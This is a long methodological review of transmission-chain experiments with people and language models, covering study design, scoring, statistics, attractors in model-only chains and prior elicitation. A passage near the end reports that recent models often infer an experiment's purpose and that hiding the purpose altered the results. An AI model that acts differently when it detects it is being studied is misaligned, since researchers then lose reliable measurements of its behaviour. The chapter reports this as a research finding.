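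In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) gave people and ChatGPT the same instructions, including one to remember the story, but people had to retell it on the next page, without the text. At each of three retellings, 55 to 60 per cent of the concepts in the human versions were new, while ChatGPT changed little after its first summary. The researchers attribute the difference to human creativity, but forgetting could explain much of it. In one story, a lonely man bored his neighbours with politics, but by the third human retelling he and his wife were fighting about politics. That may be a creative reinterpretation, or someone may have misremembered who disagreed with whom.

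This difference is a confound only when researchers want to attribute the result to the AI's preferences about content. An estimate of the AI's total effect should include the advantage, because outside the laboratory AI systems have the text in front of them and people often don't.

One remedy is to let people see the text while they write. This makes the tasks more alike, but people may copy whole sentences, and the experiment no longer captures forgetting, which drives much of the change in ordinary retelling. Researchers could instead limit the model, for example by having one copy take brief notes and another write from them. That would imitate a memory limit, but few people use AI this way. The most informative remedy is to add a condition in which people do the AI's job with the text in view, though this requires many more participants.

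### Length and polish

ChatGPT's first retellings in Breithaupt and colleagues' experiment were shorter than the human ones. A shorter text has less room for details, so differences in what survives may be due only to length. Li and colleagues asked the AI to write about as many words as people had, and they adjusted the creativity ratings for length because longer stories scored slightly higher. But matching length removes a real effect if the AI's retellings lose caveats because they are shorter.

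Differences in polish are harder to equalise. A fluent text may be easier to remember or seem more trustworthy, whatever its content. Researchers could correct the spelling and punctuation in every arm before passing a text on. But heavier editing would change the material, and using a chatbot for it would put AI into the human-only arm.

### Chatbots in the human-only arm

Online participants can bring AI into the human-only arm by using it themselves. The best estimate of how often this happens comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 per cent of 712,930 submissions, although 68 per cent of the users had relied on it at least once.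 Five per cent of the users accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The overall rate of AI use could be higher, because the histories did not cover other chatbots, which most of these people also used. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably turn to it more than the average participant does.

The rate of AI use among participants varies greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey in the summer of 2025 and flagged people who copied its questions and pasted in outside text, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the method can misclassify some participants, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

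Even a low rate of chatbot use is more serious in a chain, because one AI-written link affects every later version. If each participant in the human-only arm independently has a 1 per cent chance of using a chatbot, about 10 per cent of ten-person chains will contain at least one AI-written link. If the chance is 8 per cent, 57 per cent of chains will. These links usually make the human-only arm more like the mixed arm, so the experiment underestimates the AI's effect.

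Every way of preventing or detecting participants' use of AI has drawbacks. Researchers can ask people not to use it, but Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, warn that such reminders can make participants suspicious and change how they behave. Researchers can also block pasting. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, at least 27 per cent of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29 per cent gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Typing records show when text appears all at once, but not when someone retypes an answer from another screen. A supervised laboratory is safer but slower, and it usually draws on a narrower group of people.

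Li and colleagues banned AI, blocked pasting and recorded typing, but they still dropped 40 of 467 stories, including later versions built on suspect ones. Some of the dropped stories came from different chains but shared a plot about a dragon and a world without pain. Dropping stories afterwards wastes the work of honest participants further down the chain, so it is better to check each story before passing it on.

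### A complete design

The following design tests whether an AI summariser makes a news story sound more certain as it passes from person to person. It has four arms, and each chain has ten links.

| Arm | Links 3 and 7 | The other eight links |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | People writing from memory | People writing from memory |
| Mixed | AI with the text in view | People writing from memory |
| Human summariser | People with the text in view | People writing from memory |
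| AI-only | AI with the text in view | AI with the text in view |

The difference between the mixed and human-only arms is the AI's total effect when it replaces two people. The human-summariser arm separates the effect of having the text in view from the effect of using an AI instead of a person for the same job. Suppose 20 per cent of the story's caveats survive in the human-only arm, 30 per cent in the human-summariser arm and 20 per cent in the mixed arm. Having the text in view saves 10 per cent of the caveats and using an AI instead of a person loses 10 per cent, so the total effect is zero. The AI-only arm shows whether the AI would remove still more caveats if people did not intervene.

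The seed is an invented 200-word report from a fictional town. In the story, early tests suggest that the coating on some playground equipment may release lead. A council engineer is the source of the claim, a chemist doubts it, and the council has not yet decided what to do. Because the story is invented for the study, participants cannot have read it before and it cannot be in the model's training data. It contains several hedges and attributions, which a reteller can easily drop without feeling that the story has changed. The researchers list these hedges and attributions before the experiment starts. A full study would use several such stories, each starting the same number of chains in every arm.

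People writing from memory see the text as an image for 90 seconds and then retell it on the next page. The image prevents copying and pasting, but it excludes people who rely on screen readers and doesn't stop anyone from taking a screenshot. Everyone, including the AI, receives the same instruction: tell the next reader what the report says, in your own words. A human-only pilot study measures how long retellings usually are at each position, and every arm uses those lengths as a guide. All participants learn that some texts in the study come from AI, but not which ones.

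Each chain has ten links, which is long enough for small differences to build up and short enough to run many chains. In the mixed arm, the AI fills two of the ten links. It is a frozen version of a model that people currently use, and it starts a new conversation at each link. The first two links show how people alone change the story, and the last three show whether people begin to undo the AI's changes. Fixing the AI's positions makes these stages comparable across chains, but the result applies only to this arrangement.

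Researchers could build the experiment in PsyNet, a Python framework for online studies that Shiiku and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used. In Li and colleagues' study, PsyNet's scheduler assigned the AI to the next open place in a chain. In every arm with people, the researchers would check the typing record of each human retelling before passing it on, and ask a new participant to redo the link if the text had appeared without typing. Running one chain in each of the four arms takes 28 human retellings in total, ten of them in the human-summariser arm.

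## Scoring the chains and testing for a difference

After the playground story has passed through ten links, researchers have ten versions from each chain and must score each one numerically. The result can depend on the measure they choose. If the score mainly reflects a text's topic, they will miss the effect of an AI that changes only how certain the text sounds.

### Counting what survives

The simplest score is the number of the seed's elements that survive, as in the gossip experiment. Ideally, two people code every text without knowing which arm it came from, and the researchers report how often the two agree. Suppose the story contains this passage:

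> Early tests suggest that the coating on some playground equipment may release lead, a council engineer said. A chemist doubts the result. The council has not decided what to do.

Ten links later, it reads:

> Tests show that the coating on playground equipment releases lead. The council has not decided what to do.

The later version keeps all five elements of the topic: the tests, the coating, the equipment, the lead and the undecided council. It loses all six qualifications: "early", "suggest", "some", "may", the attribution to the engineer and the chemist's doubt. Its overall survival score would be 5 out of 11, or 45 per cent, about the same as for a version that had lost half the elements and half the qualifications. Researchers interested in certainty therefore have to count the qualifications separately.

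A program can count what survives by searching for keywords. *Lost Before Translation* follows 26 elements of a news story in one study, and in another counts a viewpoint as surviving if at least two of its keywords remain. But a text can keep the keywords and no longer attribute the viewpoint to anyone. Counting hedging words, by contrast, can miss uncertainty that the text does express. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) cites the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which is clearly uncertain but contains no hedging word.

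Other programs score a whole text for tone, toxicity or reading difficulty. They are consistent and take few resources to run, but they often measure a proxy for the property of interest. Many readability formulas use only the length of words and sentences, so a short sentence full of jargon counts as easy. Some programs also fail to distinguish between texts near the top of their scale. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier programs that rate how certain a text sounds and found that they gave high scores to almost everything, which made it hard to tell moderately certain texts from very certain ones.

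### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a language model assigns to a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and values near 0 usually mean that the texts are unrelated.

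Embedding similarity mostly captures topic. Truong and colleagues used a widely used embedding model to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which scored 0.78. In longer texts, such changes affect the score even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while a negated version scored 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

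The two playground passages would therefore probably score as very similar. In *Lost Before Translation*, the average similarity to the original was still about 0.78 when only 34 per cent of the story's elements remained. Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, and similarity stayed high. But with Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20 per cent after one paraphrase to 40 per cent after five. In one chain, the description of tiny pleural effusions changed from "could" be there to "may be present" and then "are present".

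Truong and colleagues retrained their embedding model to recognise negation, and the score for the hoax sentence fell to 0.39. But this may not help detect lost hedges, because the training treated a sentence and its hedged version as a match. Embedding similarity is still useful for checking whether a chain has changed subject.

Researchers also use embeddings to measure diversity. Li and colleagues scored each story as one minus its average similarity to the stories that other chains in the same arm had written from the same prompt. Rewording can raise this score without changing any of the plots, and they think rewording explains most of a small rise in the scores of their all-AI chains. The scores also depend on one another, since each story affects the score of every other story in its group. With many chains, treating the scores as independent can make the standard error, the usual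 measure of an estimate's uncertainty, about half as large as it should be.

### Human raters and AI judges

People can judge qualities that are hard to count. Li and colleagues had four raters score each story's creativity from 1 to 7. Each rater read eight stories, all from different chains. The raters knew that any story might come from a person or an AI, but not which arm it belonged to.

Individual ratings can be very noisy. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging several people's ratings reduces this noise. If 0.25 is roughly the reliability of one rater, then by a standard formula the average of four raters has a reliability of 0.57, and the average of ten has 0.77. But averaging can't remove a bias that the raters share. If they all find polished writing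 more credible, an AI's text may score high for credibility even after losing half its facts.

A language model can also act as the judge. Belem and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 mini each original and its rewrite, labelled only A and B, and asked which expressed the main finding with more certainty. They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average person, so it judged at least as well as a typical rater, though that is a low standard for this task.

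Such a judge's percentages depend heavily on how researchers set it up. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, the judge found a change in certainty in 44 to 75 per cent of rewrites, depending on the model. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear changes, the range was 4 to 16 per cent. An older program that rated each text separately found changes in 29 to 42 per cent of the same rewrites. Comparing arms scored by the same judge is safer than interpreting any of these figures alone, unless the judge is biased towards one arm's style. An AI judge may be biased towards writing like its own, so researchers should check a sample of its decisions against human ratings in every arm.

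Belem and colleagues also found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the original, presumably because hedges are easy to cut. When they looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still increased certainty in about half of their news rewrites, so shortening was only part of the cause.

### Why ten links are not ten independent people

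If the third person in a chain leaves out the chemist, the next seven people never read about the chemist, so one omission affects eight scores. Winter and Grice (2021) warn in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics* that treating related observations as independent can give grossly misleading results.

A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of how much information related observations contain:

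effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of links and m is the number in each chain. The within-chain correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two links are if they belong to the same chain. Twenty chains of ten links with a correlation of 0.4 give about as much information about an arm's average as 43 independent people would (200 / 4.6). The formula is approximate for chains because it assumes that any two links in a chain are equally alike, whereas neighbouring links are usually more alike than distant ones.

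Treating every link as independent makes chance differences look real. If two arms of such chains did not differ, this analysis would still find a significant difference about 36 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

The correlation between texts in the same chain varies by measure, even within one experiment. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, ran 21 chains in which five people in turn edited an AI-written news article to make it sound more human. For lexical diversity (how varied a text's vocabulary is), the variance estimates imply a correlation of about 0.88. At that level, the 105 edited texts carry about as much information as 23 independent ones, only slightly more than the number of chains. For sentence complexity, the correlation was about 0.38, equivalent to 42 independent texts. Part of this correlation arises because each chain started with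 a different article.

### A model for the whole chain

A mixed-effects model uses the scores from every link while allowing for the fact that links in the same chain are related. Winter and Wieling (2016), in *How to analyze linguistic change using mixed models*, provide a tutorial for iterated learning experiments. To compare a mixed arm with a human-only arm, the model could be:

score = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × generation + b₃ × AI × generation + chain + error

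AI is 1 in the mixed arm and 0 in the human-only arm. Generation starts at 0 for the first link, so it is 9 for the tenth.

Suppose the score is the percentage of qualifications that survive, and the analysis gives b₀ = 80, b₁ = 0, b₂ = −5 and b₃ = −2. At the first link, 80 per cent survive in both arms. The human-only chains then lose 5 points per link and reach 35 per cent at the tenth link, while the mixed chains lose 7 and reach 17 per cent. The AI's estimated effect at the tenth link is therefore a loss of 18 points, all from b₃, the difference in the rate of change.

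The chain term, which is the random effect, raises or lowers all the scores in a chain by the same amount, so ten low scores from one unlucky chain do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The error term covers the remaining variation at individual links.

Chains can also change at different rates, and a model that ignores this will understate the uncertainty in b₃. Mezeklieva first assumed that lexical diversity fell equally fast in every chain and estimated a drop of 10.4 points per generation, with a standard error of 1.33. When the model allowed each chain its own rate, the estimate stayed the same but the standard error rose to 2.04. A third version, which allowed neighbouring links to be especially alike, estimated a drop of 10.8 with a standard error of 2.15. The decline is clear in all three models, but a weaker trend might have looked significant only in the first.

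A straight line also fits the playground experiment poorly, because the AI works only at the third and seventh links and the scores may drop suddenly at each. Researchers could instead estimate a separate average for every generation in each arm. Since the same stories start chains in every arm, the model should also include a random effect for story. Otherwise, an effect driven by one unusual story could be mistaken for a general result.

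### How many chains

The calculation is easiest if researchers compare only the final links, because each chain then supplies a single score. The number of chains needed in each arm is roughly:

chains per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The d is the size of that difference in standard deviations of the final scores. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63 chains per arm, and a small correction raises this to 64. Two arms of ten-link chains therefore need 1,280 participants, or 1,152 if an AI fills two places in each mixed chain. The complete four-arm playground experiment would take 1,792 human retellings.

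With the 24 chains per arm that Li and colleagues planned, a comparison of two arms can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take nearly 400 chains per arm, or close to 8,000 links in all, and many published experiments are much smaller. Such small differences matter most for slow drift, so a null result from a few dozen chains is only weak evidence against it.

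Longer chains show how an effect develops, but dividing the same number of links among more, shorter chains gives more statistical power. Mezeklieva simulated experiments with about 105 participants and found that more chains were better than longer ones for detecting a trend. The same is true in the two-state example. With 20 per cent AI links, the gap grows from 4 points after one link to about 12 after ten, but detecting it with 80 per cent power would take about 2,100 links in total with one-link chains, 3,200 with five-link chains and 5,600 with ten-link chains.

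### A thousand runs of one model

A computer can run a thousand AI-only chains overnight, which makes the results look precise. The confidence intervals in *Lost Before Translation* come from 100 runs of Gemini 3.0 Flash for each text. They measure how much that model's output varies from run to run, but not how much another model's output would differ.

Suppose an effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, and between runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 10. A thousand runs of one model estimate that model's effect with a standard error of 0.3 points. But they estimate the average effect across models with a standard error of 5, and more runs of the same model will not reduce it. A hundred runs of each of ten models would reduce it to 1.6. Even that is optimistic, because models trained on similar text may share the same biases.

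Models differ enough that the choice of model can change the result. When Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite radiology sentences, four increased certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they reduced it. The fifth, Llama 3.3, reduced it more often than it increased it. A researcher who tested only Llama would have reached the opposite conclusion about the direction of the bias, however many runs they did.

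*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, warns that identical copies of a model can converge because of the model's own bias rather than any social process. Using one model is enough if the research question is about that model, which can be a sensible question when millions of people use it. The conclusion should then name the model and its version.

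### Broken chains and decisions made in advance

A chain breaks when a participant leaves or submits an unusable text, which happens more often with people than with AI. In Li and colleagues' study, 21 of the 29 human-only chains had all three versions of the story, compared with all 24 AI-only chains.

Leaving out broken chains biases the result if the reason for breaking is related to the outcome. Suppose 10 of 50 human-only chains break because participants give up on a garbled story that has lost all its caveats. The other 40 keep an average of 25 per cent of their caveats. The average for all 50 is 20 per cent, so dropping the broken chains makes people look more faithful than they are and exaggerates any harm from the AI.

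Mezeklieva collected one generation at a time and replaced the one unusable response before the next generation began. Replacement keeps the chain going, but it can still favour people willing to finish a difficult task, so researchers should report how many people they replaced in each arm and at which links.

Researchers preregister an experiment by filing a dated public plan before they collect data, which limits their freedom to choose whichever analysis looks best. For a chain experiment, the plan should include the main outcome, the generation at which the researchers will compare the arms, the statistical model and the number of chains. It should also include rules for excluding a link and for handling the later versions built on it. If an AI judge scores the texts, the plan should specify the judge's version, its instructions and what counts as a change.

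The plan also commits researchers to counting all their tests. Mezeklieva preregistered eight tests. The rise in writing errors along the chains had a p-value of 0.009 before correction, which would usually count as significant, but 0.061 after correcting for the other seven. Researchers can sometimes reasonably depart from a plan, as long as they report it. Mezeklieva had set a minimum response time of 12 minutes, relaxed it after seeing how quickly other participants worked, and reported that the change kept one coherent response that took 9.7 minutes.

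Basing the number of chains on the smallest difference that would matter is safer than basing it on the effect in a small pilot study, even if it requires more chains. In simulations based on Mezeklieva's ten-participant pilot, the full experiment had at least 99 per cent power to detect trends in three of five scores describing how people explained their edits. When the full experiment was run, it found no reliable linear trend in any of the five.

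## Chains made only of language models

A chain without people isolates a model's effect on a text. It shows which details disappear, what tone the text settles into and how quickly these changes happen. AI's influence on people depends partly on these tendencies, but also on how people retell the text, how many links are AI and whether anyone believes the result.

Such chains can still help researchers decide which kinds of content to test in more expensive experiments with people.

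### ChatGPT and human content biases

In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran five preregistered experiments with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each reused material from a study in which people had shown a content bias. They asked ChatGPT to summarise a story and make it shorter, omitting information if necessary. They then gave it the summary with the same request, and did the same with the second summary. They ran five of these three-step chains per experiment and measured how much of each kind of content survived.

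| Content that survived better | Compared with | Average advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that go against them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 |
| Threats | Other negative statements and neutral ones | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive details | Other details in the same invented myths | 8 |

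All five differences were statistically significant and in the same direction as in people. The largest was for product reports, in which ChatGPT kept warnings, such as the risk of spraining an ankle in a certain running shoe, and dropped most of the rest. The story with positive and negative events also contained ambiguous ones, such as a man taking an old woman's bag. ChatGPT usually retold these as negative, making the man a thief rather than a helper.

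Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT acquired these biases from its training text, because people wrote most of that text and already favoured the same kinds of content. They warn that models could magnify human biases. A model would do this only if its bias were stronger than people's or if it added a retelling to the chain. Replacing a person with an equally biased model would make no difference.

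The experiments provide some evidence that ChatGPT is more biased than people. In the original human study, gossip survived no better than accounts of everyday social dealings, but ChatGPT kept more of the gossip. ChatGPT also favoured stereotypical details from the first step, whereas people in Kashima's chains did so only later. Both comparisons rely on published human results rather than new human participants, and the gossip result comes from a single story.

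Acerbi and Stubbersfield acknowledge that one summary would have been enough to reveal ChatGPT's biases, because the model made most of its changes in the first step.

### Finding an attractor

Longer chains and less restrictive tasks can produce changes that a single output does not reveal. Perez and colleagues started with 20 texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. They used six models and three instructions ("rephrase", "take inspiration" and "continue"). They ran five chains for every combination of text, model and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains of 50 generations each. Computer programs scored each version for length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (how likely it was to be rude or disrespectful).

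The researchers then looked for attractors. For each model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final score = I + s × initial score

The slope, s, is the share of the initial difference between two seeds that remains at the end of the chain. If s is 1, a seed that starts 0.2 points higher also ends 0.2 points higher. If s is 0, all seeds end with the same score on average. The attractor's position is the score that the chain would leave unchanged, which can be found by setting the final score equal to the initial one:

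position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

With I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the position is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 and the strength is 0.6. A seed with a score of 0.9 ends at 0.66, and one with a score of 0.1 ends at 0.34, so both move 60 per cent of the way to 0.5. If the same pattern continued for another 50 generations, they would reach 0.56 and 0.44.

Strength here describes the whole chain of 50 generations. If every link covered the same share of the remaining distance, each would cover about 1.8 per cent. Researchers therefore cannot directly compare strengths from chains of different lengths.

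Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the formula gives an attractor whenever s is between −1 and 1, and s falls below 1 as soon as chains lose some trace of their seeds. A strong attractor also need not be narrow. A model that ignored the seed and wrote about a random subject would have an attractor of strength 1 even if its texts had nothing in common. Fitting a straight line also assumes only one attractor. For two of the Llama models, the positivity scores split into two clusters, so the calculated position could lie between them, where few texts end up.

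### What makes the pull stronger

The clearest result was that more open-ended tasks had stronger attractors. The "continue" task had the strongest and the "rephrase" task the weakest, with an estimated difference in strength between 0.22 and 0.42. One seed was an angry comment telling someone they were no friend of the writer, after a quarrel about the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was still a message ending a friendship, but a more polite one. The "take inspiration" chain ended with advice on building genuine relationships, and the "continue" chain with a tribute to a dead friend.

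These tasks differ in other ways besides how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues ran another experiment that varied only the permitted amount of change, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again produced stronger attractors for every property except length.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, with scores quickly falling to nearly zero. Length depended more on the model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral. Fine-tuning two models to follow instructions moved their attractors toward shorter but more difficult texts. An attractor may therefore move when a company updates its model.

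A single output can even give the wrong ranking of two models. In the "take inspiration" task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one generation, but after nine generations Llama's were much less toxic. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that one step is enough, and the difference between the tasks may explain why. A model asked for a shorter summary has little left to do once the text is short, while a model asked for something new can keep changing the text. In Perez and colleagues' own data, rephrased texts were also less likely than the others to keep changing after the first generation.

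### One hundred retellings

*Lost Before Translation* followed several kinds of content through chains of 100 links, all using Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 chains for each starting message. At each link, the researchers asked the model to share the important parts of the message with the next AI agent, and at the end of each chain they asked it to share the result with a human reader.

The first seed was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The final texts were about 50 words long and kept an average of 8.8 of the story's 26 details, with most of the losses in the first 20 links. The city's name survived in every chain and the council in half of them, but most hedges, quotations and percentages disappeared within three links. The researchers conclude that tentative claims become more certain as their hedges disappear, but this study is weak evidence for that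 because many of the claims disappeared too.

The second study tested certainty directly. It used ten texts about artificial sweeteners, whose certainty scores ranged from 2.4 (very tentative) to 7.2 (absurdly confident) on a 10-point scale. After 100 links, the tentative texts had become more certain and the confident ones less so, and the average scores all lay within 0.6 points of one another, around 4.4. In Perez and colleagues' terms, this is an attractor with a strength of about 0.9.

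Whether a model raises or lowers certainty therefore depends on the seed text. A cautious medical report may become more confident, while an advertisement may become more cautious. If a population's texts already averaged about 4.4 for certainty, such a model would make them more alike without changing the average, and a study that compared only averages would miss the effect.

In the third study, the seed described three views on how organisations should handle personal data. By the researchers' keyword count, an average of 0.9 of the three views survived. Texts that had described what different people think increasingly became lists of principles or "pillars". The share of texts that acknowledged any trade-off fell from 100 to 59 per cent. But the texts became only slightly more one-sided, as their average rating for advocacy rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 5.

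The fourth study used two texts, one about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and one about a controversial speaker at a university. Each contained four arguments, two for and two against. The chains preserved 25 per cent of the key phrases from arguments the researchers had classified as strong and 14 per cent of those from weak ones. Arguments for and against survived about equally well. Strong and weak arguments also survived about equally well when each was passed along a separate chain, so the advantage of strong arguments seems to arise when several have to fit into a short text.

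The researchers call this a filter for quality rather than ideology. However, they based their classification on earlier research about what people find persuasive and checked it only with another language model. The result may partly show that the two models favor the same arguments. Two topics are also too few to rule out a political bias on other topics.

The last pair of studies used social media posts about moving to a new city for a job. Intense emotion faded most. The emotional intensity of the most excited post fell from 6.8 to 3.7 on a 7-point scale, while that of a moderately excited post fell only from 4.0 to 3.2. The researchers also wrote posts that each expressed one emotion, and had another model classify the main emotion later in the chains.

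| Original emotion | Still the main emotion after 100 links | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

By the end of the chains, the classifier labelled 61 per cent of the posts that had expressed disgust as hopeful. This probably exaggerates the change, because the posts had become roughly neutral in tone but the classifier had to choose one of the five emotions, with no neutral option.

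### What readers made of the results

The researchers then recruited about 200 people for each type of content and showed them either an original or a version that had passed through the whole chain. People who read the AI version of the library story answered 42 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the original. Only 1 per cent of the AI version's readers could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan, presumably because it no longer mentioned him, so the lower score doesn't mean that AI writing is harder to remember.

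Readers trusted the AI versions of the sweetener texts more than the originals. On a 7-point scale, trust rose from 3.6 to 4.3 for the tentative text and from 3.2 to 4.4 for the confident one. The paper presents a gain in apparent authority alongside a loss of substance, but the two results come from different texts. The original sweetener texts were also deliberately extreme, so readers may have had good reason to prefer a moderate version. Readers found the AI version of the argument about the university speaker much less balanced than the original, and the AI versions of the emotional posts less genuine.

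The effects on opinions were much smaller. Support for the library project and for hosting the speaker did not differ significantly between the versions, and people who read the AI versions were no more willing to use sweeteners. They were less confident in their opinions about the speaker, and they rated safety as a more important consideration. Participants responded after a single reading and did not pass the text on, and no group read a version retold by people.

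### Estimating what a model expects

A chain of retellings reveals what happens to a text, but not necessarily what a model expects to be true. To estimate those expectations, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted iterated learning to GPT-4. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in a prompt without any retraining. One of their tasks concerned how long men live:

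1. A program gives GPT-4 a man's current age and asks it to predict his age at death.
2. The program picks a new age at random between 1 and that prediction.
3. It gives GPT-4 only the new age and asks for another prediction, and the process repeats.

If GPT-4 predicts 78, for example, the next man might be 23. If it then predicts 75, the man after that might be 61. GPT-4's prompt never includes its earlier answers, and a random draw replaces each prediction with much weaker evidence, so the influence of the first age soon fades. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. Under the assumptions of Griffiths and Kalish's proof, the predictions in the last round are a sample from the model's prior.

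Zhu and Griffiths chose tasks that other researchers had already used to estimate human priors. GPT-4's most common predictions for lifespans, film lengths and cake baking times were similar to people's. In a coin-flipping task, GPT-4's estimates moved toward coins that almost always land the same way, much as people in an earlier experiment had come to use one of two words almost exclusively. But people tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, while GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. Most of these comparisons are rough, because Zhu and Griffiths had access only to published graphs of the human results and compared them with GPT-4's by eye.

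They also tested whether the estimated priors could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions from the estimated prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 for the estimated prior and 0.72 for the uniform one, but the estimated prior's typical error was slightly larger. The method therefore captured something about GPT-4's expectations but added little to these predictions.

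The method also depends on GPT-4 sampling answers in proportion to their probability. If it always gave its single best guess instead, it would never predict that a ten-year-old boy would die at 20, even if it gave that outcome a small probability, because most boys of ten live to old age. The last round would then make early deaths look rarer than GPT-4 expects. Perez and colleagues defined attractors by the scores of texts partly to avoid assuming that models have priors the way people do.

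Zhu and Griffiths then applied the method to events for which no human priors were available. The median estimate was 2042 for AI with superhuman abilities and 2050 for a colony on Mars. They suggest that such results could stand in for human expectations until researchers can measure those directly. This is risky in studies of whether AI changes human beliefs, because it assumes that the models' expectations are like people's.

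### How much comes from the instructions

All these results depend on what the researchers asked the models to do. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter story, and the chains in *Lost Before Translation* became shorter after 100 requests for "the important parts". Critics could argue that such experiments mostly measure how models follow instructions.

*The PIMMUR Principles* tested this objection by repeating a telephone game that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. In the original study, the researchers told 15 AI agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible. The replication ran the same chain with that instruction, without it, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. It used embedding similarity to measure how far each message moved from the starting message.

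Similarity fell significantly faster without the instruction to be accurate, so the accuracy of the original chains was partly due to the prompt. The replication found no significant difference between giving no instruction and asking for inaccuracy, but this does not show that the two are equivalent. The estimated difference between them was 0.044, four times the 0.011 difference between chains told to be accurate and chains given no instruction. The larger difference missed significance only because its estimate was much less precise. Embedding similarity is also a poor measure of accuracy.

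The wording of an instruction seems to matter less than the task. Perez and colleagues tried five wordings of each of their three instructions with Llama 3 8B and obtained similar attractors. By contrast, *Lost Before Translation* changed the task in its final step, mentioning a human reader instead of an AI agent in the instruction and no longer asking for the important parts. The share of anxious posts that remained anxious fell by only 4 percentage points over 100 links, then by another 69 in that one step. Either change to the instruction could be responsible.

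An attractor therefore depends on both the model and the instruction. This is a serious problem for researchers who use models as substitutes for people, the practice that *The PIMMUR Principles* mainly criticizes. The paper exempts studies of how groups of AI systems behave in their own right. In research on AI influence, instructions are part of the influence being studied, because chatbots write in response to requests. Researchers should test several requests that people actually make. A chain in which a model continues a text 50 times may have a very strong attractor, but few texts outside the laboratory go through anything similar.

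The exact results also apply only to the models tested. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, and Google has released newer versions of Gemini since the one in *Lost Before Translation*. Researchers can easily run the same chains on a new model, but newer models may be more likely to recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six models from 2026 the instructions from hundreds of published simulations and asked them to infer the purpose. They were correct in 65 per cent of cases, and in 73 per cent for simulations of how information spreads. Older models were correct in 51 per cent of cases in a smaller pilot sample.

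A model that can identify an experiment when asked may still behave normally during it. But in another of the replications, about friendships between AI agents, hiding the purpose reduced the predicted pattern by 26 percentage points. A plain request to rephrase a text reveals much less about an experiment's purpose than most of these simulations do, but a model is more likely to recognize the experiment if the seed text is famous, such as "The War of the Ghosts".

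## Chains that mix people and language models

When people and a model share a chain, the people may undo the model's changes, preserve them or take them further. Few experiments have tested which happens, and most of those are small or lack a suitable human-only comparison. The results of two also seem to conflict. In one, stories written by AI alone were at first more diverse than stories written by people alone, but in the other, far less diverse.

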